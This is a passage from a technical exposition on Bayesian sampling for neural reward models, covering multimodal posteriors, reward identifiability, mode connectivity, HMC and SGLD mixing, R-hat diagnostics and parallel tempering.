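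### Two peaks, two reward functions

Suppose a woman likes her coffee hot or iced but not lukewarm. Let x be the temperature, with 2 for hot, 0 for lukewarm and −2 for iced. She compares hot with lukewarm 20 times and iced with lukewarm 20 times, and lukewarm always loses. The reward model is again a single unit, now with a bias b:

r(x) = v tanh(wx + b)

All three parameters have standard normal priors. This function can only rise or only fall with temperature, so it can't rank both extremes above the middle. At best, it explains half of her answers and gives roughly even odds on the other half. At (v, w, b) = (1, 2, −2), the reward is nearly level from iced to lukewarm and then rises. Changing the sign of w gives a falling reward that fits exactly as well, because swapping hot and iced leaves the data unchanged.

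| Reward function | P(hot over lukewarm) | P(iced over lukewarm) | P(hot over iced) | Density relative to the best constant reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising, (1, 2, −2) | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 536 |
| Falling, (1, −2, −2) | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 536 |
| Constant, (0, 0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Both units together | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 490,000 |

Every path from the rising reward to the falling one crosses v = 0 or w = 0, where the reward is constant. A constant reward gives her 40 answers a likelihood of 2^(−40), and the prior favours the origin among such rewards. The path's lowest point therefore has at most 1/536 of the density at either end. The settings in the table are round numbers close to the peaks. The actual rising peak is at about (1.5, 1.4, −1.7), where the density is 2,700 times that of the constant reward and the probability of hot over iced is 0.94. (The constant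 reward is a tiny peak in its own right, with almost none of the probability.)

Unlike the mirror images, these peaks make opposite predictions about a question she has not yet answered, so a chain that visits only one of them will give a confident prediction that is wrong half the time. Asking her the same questions again makes this problem worse. With 40 answers of each kind, the factor of 536 grows to about 26 million. A single new question, hot or iced, would give direct evidence about which peak is right.

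With a second hidden unit, the network can use one unit for the rise and the other for the fall. Their sum is high at both ends and low in the middle, as in the table's last row. The posterior density at that setting is about 920 times the density at the rising reward with an idle second unit. The second unit also removes the barrier between the rising and falling rewards. If you start from the rising reward and scale up the falling unit from zero, the density increases all the way. If you then scale down the rising unit, you reach the falling reward without the density ever dropping below its starting value. The rising and falling rewards now lie on the slopes of the same peak, although that peak has 2² × 2! = 8 equivalent copies.

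So this pair of peaks came from a network that was too small to represent her tastes. Wiese and colleagues saw something similar on curve-fitting problems. They sampled the posterior of a network with three tanh units and then removed the sign flips and reorderings from the samples. One peak remained on one dataset and three on another. The three peaks corresponded to visibly different functions, and Wiese and colleagues attribute them to the network's limited capacity. Large networks can still have rival explanations. Their extra capacity removes some barriers between peaks, but it also lets them represent many more functions that agree on the answers collected so far.

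### What no further answers of the same kind can settle

If the network has an output bias c, which shifts every score equally, the likelihood doesn't depend on c, so the posterior for c is the same as its prior. With a Gaussian prior, this is one wide peak.

Rewards for behaviour over time have a larger family of invisible changes, called potential shaping. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward R with

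R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the state that follows action a in state s, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When one adds up the discounted rewards along an endless trajectory, the γΦ(s′) from each step cancels the −Φ(s) from the next, and only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the first state. Every action available in a state s therefore has its Q\* lowered by the same Φ(s). The Boltzmann probabilities don't change at all. (Adding a constant to the reward at every step is the special case in which Φ is the same everywhere.)

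Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly which parts of the reward each kind of data leaves undetermined, assuming unlimited data and a correct likelihood. The complete behaviour of a Boltzmann demonstrator determines the reward except for potential shaping and shifts of reward between an action's possible results that keep its average the same. Comparisons of whole trajectories determine the reward except for shaping with a Φ that is equal at all starting states, and the rewards of transitions that no trajectory can reach. Comparisons of fragments of any length leave only the rewards of impossible transitions undetermined, partly because they include comparisons with an empty fragment, whose total reward is zero by definition, and these reveal the absolute level of reward.

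These ambiguities are continuous, so they produce ridges. If the parameters are the rewards themselves, the ridge is straight, and a Gaussian prior has only one high point along it. In a network's weights the ridge is curved, so the prior could have more than one. A prior that favours extremes can split even a straight ridge into separate peaks. Suppose the data fix only the sum of two states' rewards, at 1, and the prior on each reward peaks at 0 and at 1. The posterior then has one peak where the first state has all the reward and another where the second does. Ramachandran and Amir's expert could be returning to a state for its own sake or for what follows it, and this effect of the prior may be part of why they expected several peaks.

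Methods designed for separate peaks also fail on a ridge. *Multi-modal Laplace based sampling* (Egéa, Gu and colleagues, 2026) puts a Gaussian at each peak, weights it by the peak's height and width, and proves that the error shrinks as the data become more informative. The proof requires the curvature per observation to stay above a fixed positive value in every direction. Along a ridge, all the curvature comes from the prior, so the curvature per observation falls towards zero as observations accumulate.

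Most of this ambiguity is harmless while the environment stays the same, because the same behaviour remains optimal. But suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. Rewards of 4 and 0 then explain a demonstrator's behaviour exactly as well as rewards of 2 and 2. If the action later leads to the first state every time, its reward is 4 under the first reward function and 2 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that the learned reward may be essentially arbitrary for every action whose consequences change.

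### Paths between trained networks

Sommer and Rügamer describe neural-network posteriors as highly multimodal, but *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) calls it "a misnomer to even refer to the converged solutions as local optima". The disagreement is about mode connectivity, the finding that a continuous path of low training loss can join two separately trained networks.

As *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (2019) recounts, the finding surprised people because the loss can become quite high on the straight line between two trained networks. In 2018, two groups found curved paths on which it stayed almost constant. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020) describes one way to look for such a path. Given trained networks θ₁ and θ₂, one considers the curves

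θ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)ψ + t²θ₂, for t between 0 and 1

and adjusts the bending point ψ until the loss is low all along the curve.

Some of the early evidence was weaker than it looked. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025) report in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* that a bug in one group's training script had limited its results to networks that were already close together. When they ran a second group's method four times, the highest training loss on the path between networks ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, compared with about 0.01 for a trained network and 2.3 for an untrained one.

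Their own method works through the network layer by layer. It moves the weights a little towards the target network, rescales them to their original variance, trains for a few steps to bring the loss back down, and repeats. On a standard image classifier, the loss never went above 0.006. Because of the rescaling, the density under a Gaussian prior would also hardly change along the path. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) applied the method to networks that add numbers modulo 97, and in ten repetitions it found paths with a loss below about 0.0015. The paper also conjectures that all such low-loss weight settings form one connected region.

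Spare units, which opened up paths in the coffee example, can also connect mirror images. The network with v = 1.46 and w = 1.05 was separated from its mirror image by a valley where the density is 77 times lower. If we add an idle second unit with both weights at zero, its input weight can rise to 1.05 without changing the reward function, because its output weight is still zero. The output weight can then shift from the first unit to the second, keeping the total at 1.46. The first unit is now idle, so its input weight can go from 1.05 to −1.05, and then the output weight can move back with its sign reversed. The reward function stays the same throughout, so only the prior changes, and the density never drops by more than a factor of 1.7.

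For a few kinds of network, there are proofs that the parameter settings with loss below any given level form a single connected set. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* cites a proof for deep linear networks and for extremely wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer. *Model Merging* (2026) notes that this is not a general theorem about deep networks, and *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* gives a counterexample, a two-layer network with more parameters than it needs in which no low-loss path joins some of the best settings.

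We can infer little about the number of peaks from the paths. Tian and colleagues use "mode" for any trained network with low loss, whether or not it is a local maximum. The loss can also rise and fall many times along a path while staying below 0.006. With a large dataset, even a small rise in the loss can be a large drop in the posterior, because the loss is an average over the training examples while the log likelihood is a sum. With 50,000 training images, a rise of 0.001 in the average loss divides the likelihood by e^50, or about 5 × 10^21. With the 68 answers in Zhou and Biyik's main experiments, the same rise would divide it by only 1.07.

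Even a drop in density by a factor of e^50 between two peaks may not obstruct a sampler, because typical samples have much lower density than the peaks. For a Gaussian with d parameters, the log density at a typical sample is about d/2 below its maximum. With a million parameters that is 500,000, so if the log density dips by 50 along a path between two peaks, it is still far above the level at which a chain moves. The path connects the two regions at that level, but it may be so narrow that a chain hardly ever enters it, and a search for one good path doesn't measure the width.

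Comparing chains from an actual sampler gives better evidence. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran several HMC chains on an image classifier and several on a classifier of film reviews. For 91% of the predicted probabilities on images and 98% on reviews, pooling the chains gave no noticeable increase in variety over a single chain. The increase was clear for some of the weights, so the chains were exploring different parts of weight space while making much the same predictions.

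Izmailov and colleagues also plotted the posterior density on a flat slice through three samples from one Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) chain. The samples appeared to lie on three isolated peaks. The researchers consider it extremely unlikely that HMC would jump between isolated peaks, so they conclude that these are parts of one connected region that contains quite different functions. Flat slices can therefore make a posterior look more broken up than it is.

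None of these networks was a reward model. The classifiers learned from tens of thousands of labelled examples, whereas a reward model may learn from only a few dozen answers. With so few answers, the likelihood creates lower barriers between peaks, but it also rules out fewer explanations.

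## Why does a sampler stay at one peak, and how would one notice?

A chain with small steps can get from one peak to another only by passing through the valley between them. In the long run, the share of its steps that fall in the valley equals the valley's posterior probability, so if that probability is one in a million, the chain can cross at most about once in a million steps. A better acceptance rule wouldn't fix this, because a small-step chain that crossed more often would visit the valley too often and no longer sample from the posterior.

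The barrier height h is the log density at the peak minus the log density at the highest pass out of it. The density at the pass is therefore lower than at the peak by a factor of e^h, and the expected time to leave the peak grows roughly in proportion to this factor. The factor is about 150 for h = 5, 22,000 for h = 10, and nearly 500 million for h = 20.

A large step could jump over the valley, but it has to land somewhere plausible. Suppose this requires every parameter to land in the right tenth of its range. One jump in ten would then succeed with one parameter, but only one in a million with six, and a neural reward model has thousands of parameters. Nearly all large jumps therefore land where the posterior density is negligible, and the algorithm rejects them.

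### The barrier rises with the number of answers

In the one-unit network r(x) = v tanh(wx), the reward is constant at the pass between the two mirror-image peaks, so each of the person's answers has probability ½ there. Each further answer therefore halves the likelihood at the pass but hardly lowers it at the peaks.

| Comparisons | P(1 over −1) at the peak | Barrier height | Density at the peak relative to the pass |
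|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 4.3 | 77 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 10.6 | 39,000 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 23.6 | 18 billion |

Between 20 and 40 comparisons, each answer adds about 0.65 to the barrier, close to the maximum of log 2 (about 0.69). A chain that crosses easily after 10 answers will in practice never cross after 40. Missing a mirror image is harmless, but the same kind of barrier separated the rising and falling rewards for coffee, which made opposite predictions.

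With real data the barrier may grow more slowly, because an answer raises it only if the network gives that answer a lower probability at the pass than at the peak. A large network may have a pass where it fits nearly all the answers about as well as it does at the peak. One example is the route through an idle hidden unit, along which the density never fell by more than a factor of 1.7.

### Why momentum seldom helps

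Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is slowed by the same factor as the random walk, e^(−h). Its sliding puck can coast uphill, but only as high as its energy in the direction of the pass allows. Near a Gaussian peak, the total energy (kinetic plus potential) along any one direction follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so it exceeds h with probability e^(−h).

In a network with a million parameters, the random kick supplies about 500,000 units of kinetic energy, far more than any barrier in the table, but this energy is spread over a million directions, with an average of half a unit in each. On a landscape that isn't Gaussian, the directions exchange energy as the puck slides, but this does little to help it cross a barrier. Once the chain has settled into a region, the momentum in any given direction follows the same standard Gaussian at every moment of the slide.

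Mangoubi, Pillai and Smith (2018), in *Does Hamiltonian Monte Carlo mix faster than a random walk on multimodal densities?*, conclude that HMC often does not. They study two equal Gaussian peaks at −1 and 1, each with standard deviation σ, and let σ shrink. They tune both samplers to a single peak, so the random walk's steps and HMC's trajectories are both about as long as the peak is wide. They compute the spectral gap, which is roughly one divided by the number of iterations before a chain's position hardly depends on where it started. For both samplers, the gap shrinks like e^(−1/(2σ²)). This factor is about 1 in 270,000 at σ = 0.2, and 1 in 5 × 10^21 at σ = 0.1.

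Their explanation is that the gradient near one peak carries no information about the other. The gradient is very useful within a single peak, where the running time of a well-tuned HMC sampler often grows like the fourth root of the number of parameters, while a random walk's grows in proportion to that number. For a million parameters, those factors are about 32 and a million. So Neal can be right that HMC works much better than a random walk on neural networks, even if it is no better at crossing the barriers between peaks.

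The same paper gives a bound that one can apply to other posteriors. Let S be the region around one peak, ∂S its boundary, and T the trajectory length in simulated time (the step size times the number of leapfrog steps). For a chain that has settled into the posterior,

P(leave S in one iteration) ≤ (T/2) × ∫ p(θ | D) dθ over ∂S / P(S)

The integral adds up the posterior density along the boundary, so the bound is very small when the boundary runs where the density is very low. In the earlier example of two peaks at −5 and 5 with standard deviation 1, the density at the midpoint is 1.5 × 10^(−6) and P(S) is ½. With T = 1, the chain needs on average at least 670,000 iterations to cross. For the one-unit reward network, again with T = 1, the bound gives a minimum average of roughly 120 iterations after 10 comparisons, 50,000 after 20, and 20 billion after 40. These numbers are close to the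 density ratios in the table.

The bound also shows why longer trajectories don't solve the problem. Doubling T at most doubles the chance of crossing, and it doubles the number of gradient evaluations. Tuning can help a random walk more, because the wait in the two-Gaussian example no longer grows exponentially if the steps are about as long as the distance between the peaks. But Mangoubi and colleagues point out that choosing that step length requires knowing where the peaks are, which users seldom do.

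These results apply to an idealised HMC that simulates the motion exactly. Mangoubi and colleagues expect similar bounds for the no-U-turn sampler (NUTS), but haven't proved them. They also say HMC should do better than a random walk when one of the peaks is long, thin and curved like a banana. A random walk may take longer to travel along that peak than to cross the barrier, whereas HMC travels along it quickly.

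They leave open whether HMC has an advantage when a narrow passage of high density connects the peaks. For neural networks, this is the case most worth understanding, because people have found paths between trained networks.

### A stuck chain can look healthy

Successive samples in a chain resemble each other, so a thousand of them carry less information than a thousand independent draws. The effective sample size measures how much less:

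ESS = N / (1 + 2 Σ ρ_k)

Here N is the number of samples, ρ_k is the correlation between samples k steps apart, and the sum runs over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. If ρ_k = 0.9^k, then 1,000 samples are worth 53 independent ones.

In practice, one estimates the correlations from the chain itself. Suppose a chain of 1,000 samples has stayed at the peak at −5, and that ρ_k = 0.5^k within the peak. Its effective sample size is 333, which looks good. The estimated mean is −5, with a standard error of 0.055, but the true mean is 0, about 91 standard errors away. The effective sample size is correct only for the one peak the chain has visited.

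The usual remedy is to run several chains from different starting points and compare them with a statistic called R-hat, which goes back to work by Gelman and Rubin in 1992. One picks a single number to monitor, such as a weight or a predicted probability, and records it in M chains of N samples each. Let W be the average variance within a chain, and V the variance of the M chain means. Then

R-hat = √( [ (N − 1)/N × W + V ] / W )

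The numerator estimates the variance of all the chains pooled together. If every chain explores the same distribution, V is close to zero and R-hat is close to 1. If the chains are in different places, pooling them adds variance and R-hat rises.

Suppose a posterior has two equal peaks at +1 and −1, each with variance 0.01, and one long chain stays at each peak. The chain means are +1 and −1, so their variance is V = (1² + 1²)/(2 − 1) = 2. R-hat is then √(2.01/0.01), or about 14, which is large enough to make the problem obvious.

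If both chains are at +1, V is nearly zero and R-hat is about 1, but the samples miss half the posterior. If each chain is equally likely to end up at either peak, all the chains end up at the same one half the time with two chains, a quarter of the time with three, and only 0.2% of the time with ten. But a peak that holds half the posterior probability can be hard to reach, so that few starting points lead to it. If only 1% do, ten chains will all miss the peak 90% of the time, and a hundred chains 37% of the time.

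A large R-hat doesn't measure how much weight each peak should get either. If seven chains end up at one peak and three at the other, the split reflects where the chains started and needn't be close to the peaks' posterior probabilities.

### Weights raise false alarms, predictions can hide real ones

The disagreement between the chains at +1 and −1 could also be harmless. Suppose the monitored number is the weight v in the one-unit network, and w is also near +1 in the first chain and near −1 in the second. R-hat for each weight is about 14. But both chains represent the same reward function, and both give a probability of about 0.82 that the person prefers x = 1. R-hat for the predictions is about 1, and one chain would have been enough for them.

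With three tanh units, every reward function can be produced by 48 equivalent weight settings, so two chains that start independently will usually end up at different ones. In larger networks this is practically certain. Sommer and Rügamer call diagnostics on the weights uninformative for networks of this kind.

The natural remedy is to compute R-hat on the network's predictions. *Connecting the Dots* (2024), a study of sampling and mode connectivity, describes two common versions. The first is a separate R-hat for the prediction on each held-out test example, which gives a histogram of values. The second is a single R-hat for a performance score, such as each sampled network's average error on the test set.

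The single score is convenient but discards a lot of information. *Connecting the Dots* notes that a score based on average error ignores the uncertainty of the predictions. A single score can also miss opposite predictions. The rising and falling rewards for coffee explain the woman's 40 answers equally well, so if the score is the likelihood of her answers, R-hat will be about 1. Yet at their peaks, one reward function gives hot over iced a probability of 94% and the other gives it 6%. An R-hat computed on that one question would reveal the disagreement.

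Computing R-hat separately for each prediction still checks only the questions in the test set. Sommer and Rügamer warn that diagnostics on predictions can promote "misleading homogeneity". Two chains may agree on every test question while their reward functions differ elsewhere. Test questions usually come from the same source as the training data, where rival explanations of that data are most likely to agree. Sommer and Rügamer consider finding a better diagnostic for neural networks an open problem.

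For reward models, R-hat is more reliable on score differences or choice probabilities than on raw scores. Chains with different output biases would give a large R-hat on the raw scores even if all their predictions agreed. Potential shaping causes the same false alarm when a reward model learns from demonstrations, so predicted action probabilities are safer to compare than rewards.

### What happened when cost was hardly a limit

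In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on neural networks at a scale impractical for ordinary use. Their main image classifier, a 20-layer network called ResNet-20-FRN, learned to sort 40,960 small CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes. Their film-review classifier combined convolutional and recurrent layers. They computed every gradient on the whole dataset and split the work over 512 of Google's TPU chips.

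They ran three chains for each network. On CIFAR-10, each sample took 70,248 leapfrog steps and about an hour. They discarded the first 50 samples of each chain, because accuracy was still rising slowly, and kept the next 240. Together, the three CIFAR-10 chains needed more than 60 million passes through the data, compared with 500 for a single network trained normally. The film-review chains took 24,836 steps per sample, and they kept 400 samples from each.

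The agreement described earlier, on more than nine in ten predicted probabilities, means an R-hat below 1.1, whereas some of the weights had very large values. (Their software uses a version of R-hat without the square root and with a small correction. The pair of chains at +1 and −1 would score about 301 on it, and with three chains its threshold of 1.1 corresponds to about 1.04 in the version above.)

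For a fixed amount of compute, two or three chains predicted only slightly better than one long chain. Izmailov and colleagues took this as a sign that barriers hardly obstruct HMC. The result is decent evidence that the chains weren't trapped in regions with very different predictions on ordinary images. But all three chains could have missed the same region, and Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that an undiscovered region could always hold most of the probability.

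The surprising results came from testing the networks on CIFAR-10-C, which contains the same kind of photographs corrupted in 16 ways. The table shows each method's accuracy and how often its most likely class matches that of the HMC reference. For HMC itself, the table compares one chain with the other two combined.

| Method | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement, ordinary | Agreement, corrupted |
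|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% | 86.0% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% | 79.3% |
| One trained network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% | 72.0% |

HMC was the most accurate of the three on ordinary photographs and slightly worse than a single trained network on corrupted ones. Izmailov and colleagues suspect the reason is that each HMC sample fits the training data less well than a trained network does. Averaging many samples more than makes up for this on ordinary images, but not on corrupted ones. In a smaller experiment with handwritten digits and heavy noise, a trained network classified nearly 60% correctly, while a single HMC sample classified about 20% correctly.

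They suggest that an approximate Bayesian method that does well on corrupted images may be approximating the posterior poorly. If so, good performance on shifted data is not evidence that a sampler has converged. In his 2022 talk, Neal was puzzled by the poor results on shifted data and by the finding that the width of the prior had little effect. He wanted to repeat the experiments with better step sizes and with prior widths that the sampler could adjust.

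Izmailov and colleagues released their samples, and *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) used them to measure how often the chains agreed with each other. The chains agreed on 90% of images in the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, but on fewer than 60% in some of the other datasets, which included corrupted photographs. Artificial chains built by resampling the released samples agreed on more than 94% of images in every dataset, so random variation between samples can't explain why the real chains agreed less. Each real chain seems to have explored a somewhat different set of functions, and the differences became large only on unusual images.

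This considerably weakens the original conclusion that HMC mixes well in function space. That was true for photographs like those in the training set. For a reward model, the disagreement on unfamiliar inputs is the more worrying result, because a system trained against the reward model will produce outcomes unlike those the annotators compared.

Later work has also moved away from a few very long chains. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) represented each posterior of a 20-layer image network by eight independent samples, taking 10,000 passes through the data for each. It used a version of HMC that computes gradients from small batches of data. The cost per posterior was 80,000 passes, about 750 times less than in the 2021 study, and the accuracy matched or slightly exceeded that of several earlier studies. Eight samples were enough to bring accuracy within 1% of its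 final value. But accuracy on ordinary test images is easy to satisfy, and eight points can't reveal how much probability lies around each of them. (Running many chains in parallel brings its own difficulties with weighting the peaks.)

### Checks that can expose a missed peak

The samples contain no evidence of a peak that no chain has visited, so any useful check has to use something from outside the run. The simplest check is to start chains in places that differ as much as possible. If 10% of starts lead to a peak, ten chains will all miss it 35% of the time, and thirty chains will all miss it 4% of the time.

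Many people use a warm start, which saves a lot of time by beginning the chain at a network that ordinary training has already fitted to the data. But chains that start from copies of the same trained network are hardly dispersed, so their R-hat will be reassuring even if they have all missed the other peaks. Separately trained networks are better starting points, although they can still be concentrated at the peaks that training finds easily.

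One can also test whether the chains have missed a particular alternative. Suppose the networks in every chain predict that the woman prefers hot coffee to iced. One can add invented answers in which she prefers iced, train a network on the enlarged dataset, and then start a chain from that network using only the original data. If the chain drifts back to predicting hot, the alternative probably wasn't a separate peak. If it keeps predicting iced, the other chains have missed a region of the posterior, and one still has to estimate how much probability that region holds.

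Longer runs help reveal slow drift, like the rising accuracy during the first 50 iterations on CIFAR-10, but they help much less with crossing barriers. The wait to cross a barrier of height h grows like e^h, so doubling the length of a run only makes up for a barrier that is higher by log 2, or 0.69. In the one-unit network, one extra answer from the person raises the barrier by about that much. If a week-long run shows no crossing, a month-long run probably won't show one either.

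A stronger check uses simulated data, for which the true function is known. Izmailov and colleagues drew a random function from a network with three hidden layers of 100 units each, generated 120 noisy data points from it in three separate intervals, and ran two HMC chains. The chains made almost identical predictions, and the true function lay within three standard deviations of the average prediction everywhere. This is encouraging, but the test wasn't severe, because both chains started close together, with weights whose standard deviation was 0.005, one-twentieth of the prior's. A single dataset also can't show whether the uncertainty is the right size.

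Repeating the exercise many times gives a much sharper test. Each time, one draws a reward network from the prior, simulates its answers to the comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise, runs the sampler without the true parameters, and checks whether the 90% interval for a comparison not in the data contains the true value. About 90% of the intervals should contain it. But suppose the posterior usually has two equal, well-separated peaks with different predictions, and each run finds one of them at random. The truth will be at the other peak half the time, so only about 45% of the intervals will contain it. R-hat would not detect this problem if all the chains in a run were at the same peak.

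However, the simulated answers must be able to produce separate peaks. Answers simulated from the one-unit network would rarely have produced the two peaks of the coffee example, so a sampler could have passed the test and then got stuck on the woman's real answers. It is safer to draw the simulated rewards from a richer network than the one that will learn them. The learner's model is then wrong, so its intervals no longer have to contain the truth exactly 90% of the time, but chains from different starts should still agree.

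## Which methods help a sampler cover several peaks?

A sampler can collect samples from several peaks either by helping a single chain cross the valleys between them or by starting many chains at different peaks and letting each explore its own surroundings. Most recent work on large networks starts many chains because this takes far less computation, but this method doesn't determine how much weight each peak should get.

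### Noisy gradients and cyclical step sizes

Langevin dynamics is gradient descent with added noise. With U(θ) = −log[p(D | θ) p(θ)] as before and a step size γ, every step is

θ ← θ − γ ∇U(θ) + √(2γ) ζ

where ζ is a fresh draw from a standard Gaussian for each parameter. Without the noise, the chain would run to the nearest peak and stop. The factor √(2γ) is just large enough that, for very small γ, the chain visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

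In 2011 Welling and Teh proposed a cheaper version, stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of the data. With B comparisons out of N in the batch, the estimate is

∇U(θ) ≈ −∇log p(θ) − (N/B) Σ ∇log σ(z_i)

where the sum runs over the batch and z_i is the score gap between the outcome the person chose and the one she rejected. The factor N/B makes the estimate correct on average, but each estimate is off by a random amount. This adds noise that the update rule doesn't allow for, and SGLD has no accept-or-reject test to correct it.

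For a single parameter whose posterior is a Gaussian with variance 1, the chain settles at a variance of

(1 + γs²/2) / (1 − γ/2)

where s² is the variance of the error in the gradient. When the model fits well, s² is roughly N/B in these units, so 50,000 examples in batches of 500 give s² ≈ 100. At γ = 0.01 the chain's variance is then 1.51, half as much again as it should be. At γ = 0.001 it is 1.05, but the chain takes about 1,000 steps instead of 100 to forget where it was.

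A Gaussian with variance 1.51 has a density proportional to exp(−U/1.51). Physicists call the number that divides U the temperature, T. Raising T from 1 lowers every barrier from h to h/T, so minibatch noise helps a chain cross valleys, but it does this by making the chain sample from a flatter distribution than the posterior.

In a network, the gradient noise is also stronger in some directions than in others. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, measured how this affects samplers' accuracy on three ten-dimensional distributions with known averages. They added artificial noise that was typically larger than the gradient and tuned the step size for each sampler. On a Gaussian with very unequal widths, SGLD's squared bias (in standardised units) was 0.033 when the noise was the same in all directions, and 0.33 when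 it varied with direction and position. A sampler with exact gradients had a squared bias of 0.0001.

Computing the exact gradient for 68 answers takes little compute, so there is no reason to accept this bias. The bias is harder to avoid when a large language model has to score tens of thousands of long answers.

Cyclical SGLD uses the flattening on purpose. It runs in cycles of C steps, and the step size at step k of a cycle is

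γ_k = (γ₀/2) [1 + cos(πk/C)]

Each cycle begins with large steps, which can move the chain off its peak, and ends with tiny ones, which let it settle. The user keeps only samples from the later part of each cycle. In one experiment, Sommer, Diao and colleagues set the largest step to 200 times the smallest.

Cyclical SGLD can still visit the peaks in the wrong proportions. If two peaks of the same shape hold 90% and 10% of the posterior probability, their ratio at temperature T is 9^(1/T) to 1 instead of 9 to 1. If the large steps amount to a temperature of 10, the heavier peak holds only 55%. When the step size then shrinks too quickly for the chain to cross between the peaks, about 55% of the cycles, and so about 55% of the kept samples, end at the heavier peak. Shrinking the step size slowly enough to fix this would mean waiting for the chain to cross the barrier at low temperature, which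 the cycles were meant to avoid.

The only direct test of coverage in the same paper uses a mixture of 25 equal Gaussians on a five-by-five grid, with eight further dimensions that have a single peak. In a million steps, one chain of cyclical SGLD and one of the paper's own sampler each reached many of the peaks, and ten chains of the paper's sampler found all 25. However, the barriers between these peaks are much lower than the one in the one-unit reward network, where 20 answers were enough to produce a barrier height of 10.6. The peaks in the test are 2 apart and each has a standard deviation of 0.55, so the density midway between neighbours is 38% of its value at the peaks, which gives a barrier height of about 1.

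### Parallel tempering

Parallel tempering also uses heat to cross barriers, but it keeps the posterior exact. It runs several chains at once, and chain i samples from a density proportional to exp(−U/T_i). The coldest chain has T = 1 and is the only one whose samples count. From time to time the algorithm proposes that two chains exchange their parameter settings, and accepts with probability

min(1, exp((1/T_i − 1/T_j)(U_i − U_j)))

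where U_i and U_j are the values of U at the two settings. This is the Metropolis-Hastings rule applied to the pair. Before the swap, the joint density is proportional to exp(−U_i/T_i − U_j/T_j), and afterwards to exp(−U_j/T_i − U_i/T_j). The ratio of the second to the first is the exponential in the formula.

With T_i = 1, T_j = 2, U_i = 10 and U_j = 12, the probability is exp(−1), or 37%. If the hot chain has found a setting with U below 10, the swap always succeeds. The hot chains cross the barriers between peaks, and the swaps pass the settings they find to the cold chain. For a barrier of height 20, the factor of e^20 (nearly 500 million) falls to e^4, or 55, at T = 5. Since every swap satisfies detailed balance, the cold chain ends up with the right share of samples at each peak. None of the methods in this section that need less computation guarantees this.

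Swapping between temperatures requires many chains when the model has many parameters. For a Gaussian posterior with d parameters, U is about Td/2 at temperature T, so two chains at rather different temperatures have very different values of U and almost never swap. For about half the swaps to succeed, neighbouring temperatures can differ by only a factor of 1 + √(2/d). Covering the range from T = 1 to T = 5 then takes about 75 chains with 4,096 parameters and about 1,100 with a million. A setting also has to move at random through all of these temperatures, one swap at a time.

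There may be a way around this for a reward model learned from few answers. Dividing only the log likelihood by T, and leaving the prior alone, makes the swap probability depend only on how well each setting fits the answers. With 68 answers, the data can inform at most about 68 directions, however many parameters the network has, and the same calculation with d = 68 gives about ten chains. This estimate is rough because it assumes a roughly Gaussian posterior in those directions, but parallel tempering looks more practical for small preference datasets than its reputation among people who train image classifiers suggests.

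### Many chains from trained networks

The most popular approach to large networks today is the Bayesian deep ensemble. It warm-starts a chain at each of several separately trained networks and averages the predictions of all the samples with equal weight. Sommer and Rügamer argue that a single long chain explores less efficiently as the number of parameters grows, because its successive samples become more alike. They add that separate chains can run in parallel on different machines.

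Several recent ensembles use microcanonical samplers for the chains. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) gives its puck a random kick and lets it speed up and slow down. In a microcanonical sampler the puck always moves at the same speed, and the gradient only steers:

dθ/dt = u

du/dt = −(I − uuᵀ) ∇U(θ) / (d − 1)

Here u is the unit vector giving the direction of motion, and d is the number of parameters. The matrix I − uuᵀ removes the part of the gradient that points along u, so the gradient can change the direction of motion but not the speed. The standard version adds small random turns.

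Instead of adding those turns, Sommer and colleagues rely on the errors in minibatch gradients to produce them. They prove that, in the limit of small steps, these errors distort the posterior unless they are equally large in all directions. They therefore keep a running estimate of how noisy each parameter's gradient is and rescale the parameters to even out the noise. On the unequal Gaussian with the most difficult noise, this gave a squared bias of 0.093, compared with 0.33 for SGLD and 0.0001 with exact gradients.

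For large networks, the sampler also needed a check for bad steps. The exact motion conserves a form of energy, so a jump in energy indicates a bad step. The sampler undoes any step whose energy error is above the 98th percentile of recent errors. Performance collapsed without this check.

Minibatches also reduce performance in small networks. On a dataset about the energy use of buildings, the microcanonical sampler with exact gradients scored 2.20 on log predictive density, the average log probability density the model gave to held-out outcomes. The minibatch version scored 1.67 with the same number of steps and 2.02 with the same number of passes through the data. Sommer and colleagues say that equal passes close the gap entirely, which is a fair summary of their other two datasets, but on this one a gap of 0.18 remained.

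Constant speed doesn't help a chain leave its peak, because the low density in the valley still limits how often it can cross, as it does for HMC. A Bayesian deep ensemble covers several peaks because its chains start from different points.

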